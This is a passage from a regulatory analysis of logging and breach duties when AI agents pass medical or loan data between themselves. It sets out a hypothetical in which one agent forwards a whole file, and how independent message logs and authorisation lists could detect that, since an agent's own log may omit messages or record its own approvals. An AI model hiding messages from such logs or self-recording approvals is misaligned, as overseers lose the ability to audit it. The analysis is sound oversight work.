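| Agents read the credit report, payslips and transactions (tool inputs and outputs) | Safeguards Rule: reasonable. Regulation B: explicit for information used in the decision. AI Act: reasonable | Safeguards Rule: reasonable. Regulation B: silent | Safeguards Rule: reasonable. GDPR: explicit |
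| Income agent reports a monthly income (inter-agent message) | Safeguards Rule: disputed. Regulation B: reasonable. AI Act: reasonable | Safeguards Rule: disputed. Regulation B: silent | Safeguards Rule: disputed. GDPR: disputed for each agent |
| Coordinating agent saves the income and score (shared memory) | Safeguards Rule: disputed. Regulation B: reasonable | Safeguards Rule: disputed. Regulation B: silent | Safeguards Rule: explicit on disposal. GDPR: explicit |
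| Coordinating agent briefs the letter agent (inter-agent message) | Safeguards Rule: disputed. Regulation B: disputed. AI Act: disputed | Safeguards Rule: disputed. Regulation B: silent | Safeguards Rule: disputed. GDPR: disputed for each agent |
| Officer signs and sends the letter (final output, stored file) | Regulation B: explicit | Regulation B: silent | GDPR: explicit |
| Applicant pays the fee by card (tool input) | PCI DSS: reasonable | PCI DSS: explicit | PCI DSS: explicit |
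| Lender pays out an approved loan (tool input) | New York: reasonable | New York: silent | GDPR: explicit |
| Prompts and replies remain in the logs (system logs) | Safeguards Rule: silent on content | Safeguards Rule: reasonable | Safeguards Rule: explicit on disposal. PCI DSS: explicit. GDPR: explicit |

The lender has a stronger duty to keep the income agent's report than the hospital has to keep any message between its agents, because Regulation B requires lenders to keep information used in evaluating an application. The lender could argue that the briefing for the letter agent was not used in the evaluation, because it came after the calculation.

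The Safeguards Rule has a gap for first-time applicants. The FTC defines customer information as records about a "customer", someone with a continuing relationship with a financial institution. A loan applicant is a "consumer" even if the lender refuses the loan, but a refused application doesn't create a continuing relationship. The applicant in the example already has a history with the lender, so the rule covers the file. If the lender refuses a first-time applicant, the limits on access to customer information may cover only data that came from another financial institution, such as the applicant's bank.

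In the EU, the AI Act's logging requirements take effect on 2 December 2027. The Act's duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). A European lender must therefore already tell applicants when they are dealing with a chatbot, but the Act doesn't yet require it to log messages between its agents.

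A US bank would follow security guidelines instead of the Safeguards Rule, and those guidelines don't explicitly require a log of authorised users' actions. Regulation B would apply unchanged. A British lender must keep records that let the FCA check its compliance, which is a reasonable basis for keeping the income agent's report. The Singaporean and Dubai documents on agents would add no binding requirements.

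### What the rules share and where they part

Most of these rules are written for a person opening a record in a database. The exceptions are brief, such as HIPAA's reference to "software programs" with access rights and PCI DSS's provisions on system accounts. No binding rule in the tables mentions messages between agents, though some advisory documents discuss them, such as the Spanish data protection guidance and Singapore's framework for agentic AI.

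The regulated firm also remains responsible under the rules when it buys an agent instead of building one. HIPAA and the GDPR impose some duties directly on the vendor too, and the AI Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer.

They differ more in what triggers a record-keeping duty and what follows from it.

| Rule | Trigger | How long to keep the record | If a vendor runs the agent | Can internal sharing alone be a breach? |
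|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Activity in a system that holds or uses PHI | Six years for required documents; disputed for raw logs | The vendor must keep its own log, but the hospital has no automatic right to see it | Yes, in principle |
| Safeguards Rule | Activity of an authorised user | No period set | The lender must oversee the vendor; the rule doesn't say who holds the log | Disputed; probably no duty to notify |
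| Rule 17a-4, for brokers | A business communication or another listed record | Mostly three or six years | The broker stays responsible for required records | Not covered; probably not under Regulation S-P |
| Regulation B | An application for credit and the decision on it | 25 months for consumers | The lender stays responsible | Not covered |
| GDPR | Any processing of personal data | No longer than necessary | The vendor must allow audits | It can break the minimisation rule; a duty to notify also needs a security failure |
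| AI Act | A high-risk use | At least six months | Each party keeps the logs it controls | Not covered |

These differences can mean that similar messages must be handled in opposite ways. If a broker's research agent reports that a customer may need money within two years, the broker probably has to keep the full report for at least three years. If an agent at an EU hospital sends a colleague's agent a similar summary of a patient, the hospital may have to delete the text as soon as it no longer needs it.

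Vendors are a difficulty under every rule. A lender must choose vendors that can protect customer information, require them by contract to do so and periodically assess their safeguards (eCFR, *Elements*). The lender would find it hard to assess an agent without seeing its logs. Under HIPAA, a hospital that knows of a pattern of serious contract violations by a vendor must take reasonable steps to end it and, if those fail, end the contract where feasible (eCFR). The hospital is more likely to know of violations if it has access to the vendor's logs.

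### One failure in both workflows

Suppose both workflows produce the correct final output, but one agent in each has passed on the whole file. The hospital's coordinating agent sent the criteria agent the full chart when only the diagnosis, the procedure and the weeks of treatment were needed, much as the scheduling agent described by El Yagoubi and colleagues did. The lender's coordinating agent gave the letter agent the payslips and three months of bank transactions along with the reasons for the decision.

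Neither failure would show in the outputs. The nurse and the insurer see a proper request, and the loan officer and the applicant see an accurate letter. The access logs look normal too, because the records agent had a reason to search the chart and the income agent had to read the payslips.

At the hospital, the evidence could be in the agents' log, the vendor's log of what it received, or a gateway's log if the hospital has a gateway. The vendor's staff might notice the extra data, but they have little reason to look for it. The lender has no vendor in this workflow, so the failure would appear only in the lender's own record of the message.

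#### What the hospital would owe

Because the message broke the minimum necessary standard, HIPAA presumes a breach unless the hospital can show that the risk was low. eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* exempts accidental disclosures between two authorised people at the same organisation. That exception doesn't apply here because the hospital and the vendor are separate organisations.

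The hospital still has a good chance of avoiding a notice, because the vendor must also follow HIPAA and can delete the chart. To prove that the risk was low, the hospital would want logs from the vendor showing that nobody opened the chart and that the criteria agent didn't forward it. Without a right to those logs, it would have to rely on the vendor's word.

If it can't prove that the risk was low, it must notify the patient within 60 days. It must also record the breach and report it to HHS within 60 days of the end of the calendar year. An agent that makes this mistake once may well repeat it with every request. If a breach affects 500 or more patients, HHS must be notified at the same time as the patients. It is unclear whether hundreds of identical messages would count as one breach.

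The 60 days could begin the day the vendor's staff notice the extra data. HIPAA treats a hospital as knowing what its legal agents know, and a vendor that works under the hospital's control may be a legal agent.

The answer is less certain if the chart never leaves the hospital, as when the records agent sends all of it to the coordinating agent. The exception for disclosures within one organisation fits these facts, but it refers to a "person", and an AI agent isn't one. NCVHS asked HHS in 2016 to define when exceeding the minimum becomes a breach. One of its examples was a provider that sends an insurer more data than the insurer needs to process a claim. HHS does not seem to have published a definition since.

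#### What the lender would owe

The lender probably does not have to notify anyone. Even if the mistake affected 500 consumers, the FTC's threshold for notification, a letter agent running on the lender's own servers has arguably not acquired their information without authorisation.

That conclusion is open to some doubt, because the FTC refers to authorisation by the person the information is about, not by the lender. The applicant supplied payslips to prove their income and might not have agreed to any other use. Kelley Drye's *Safeguards Snafu*, a law firm's critique, points out that the rule now has two inconsistent definitions of a breach. The other definition, of a "security event", includes misuse of stored information. A lender might therefore have to mention the failure in its annual report to its board without having to tell the FTC.

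It is also uncertain whether the lender broke the Safeguards Rule's limit on access. If an agent's access counts as access by the employee it works for, the letter agent was allowed to read whatever the loan officer was, which may well have been the whole file. A hospital could make a similar argument under HIPAA's role-based limits about messages between its agents.

If the lender refused the loan and the applicant alleged religious discrimination, the message log that reveals the failure could also help the lender, because it would show that the letter agent received the transactions only after the decision.

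#### In the EU

Either failure could break the GDPR's minimisation rule, but the organisation would have to report it only if it also involved a security failure and was likely to put people at risk. The hospital's message to another company is more likely to need reporting than the lender's internal one.

### The smallest set of records

A US hospital could meet HIPAA's explicit duties in this workflow with the following records:

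- a log of activity in each system that holds or uses electronic PHI, with a unique identifier for each user;
- written procedures for reviewing that log;
- a risk analysis, and access policies that justify any role's access to whole charts;
- records of security incidents and their outcomes, and of any breach assessments and notices;
- contracts with the vendors that handle PHI.

It must keep the documents that the Security Rule requires for six years. How long it must keep the activity log itself is disputed.

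The lender needs a different set:

- a log of authorised users' activity;
- a written risk assessment, an incident response plan and an annual report to the board;
- contracts that require vendors to protect customer information;
- the application, the information used to evaluate it and the decision letter, for 25 months;
- logs of access to card data for 12 months, unless a payment company keeps that data out of the lender's systems;
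- where its risk assessment calls for them under New York's rule, records that can reconstruct large payouts, for five years, and audit trails for serious cyber incidents, for three.

A hospital could have every record on its list without a copy of any message between agents. The lender would probably have the income agent's report, because it is information used in the evaluation, but not necessarily the message to the letter agent. Both organisations could therefore meet their explicit record-keeping duties and still miss the failure.

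### What a firm must add to detect the failure

To detect the failure, each organisation needs a message log recorded independently of the agents' own software. It also needs a list of what each recipient may receive for each task, and software that checks the log against that list.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains why even an independent log is not enough on its own. A gateway's log would include a message that the agent's own log omitted, but it would not show whether anyone authorised it. To establish that nobody did, an auditor also needs a complete list of authorisations from an independent source, because agents often record their own approvals.

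Giving a reader both logs is a poor substitute for comparing them automatically. Dai and colleagues found that giving models the independent log along with the agent's record did not make them better at identifying the fault the agent had worked on.

A whole file is at least easier to detect than a single unneeded field. A scanner that catches only 36% of items such as diagnoses, the rate Ogundoyin and Ikram measured, would miss all ten items in a set about 1% of the time if its misses were independent. Real misses tend to cluster, so the actual rate would be higher. A length check would also help, because a message that should contain three facts should not be 40 pages long.

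A second language model could examine messages that simpler checks can't classify, but Lee and colleagues point out that this adds another processor of the data. If an outside company hosts the second model, the hospital would make one more disclosure to a business associate to check the first model.

The hospital should begin with a gateway between its coordinating agent and the vendor, since the message to the vendor is the most likely to require a breach notice. The lender's failure happened between two of its own agents, so it needs to record all the links between the coordinating agent and the other three. It could also make this failure much less likely by limiting the letter agent to a short form with the applicant's name and address, the decision and the main reasons. The form would have no field for a payslip, and the lender could check each form automatically before passing it on.
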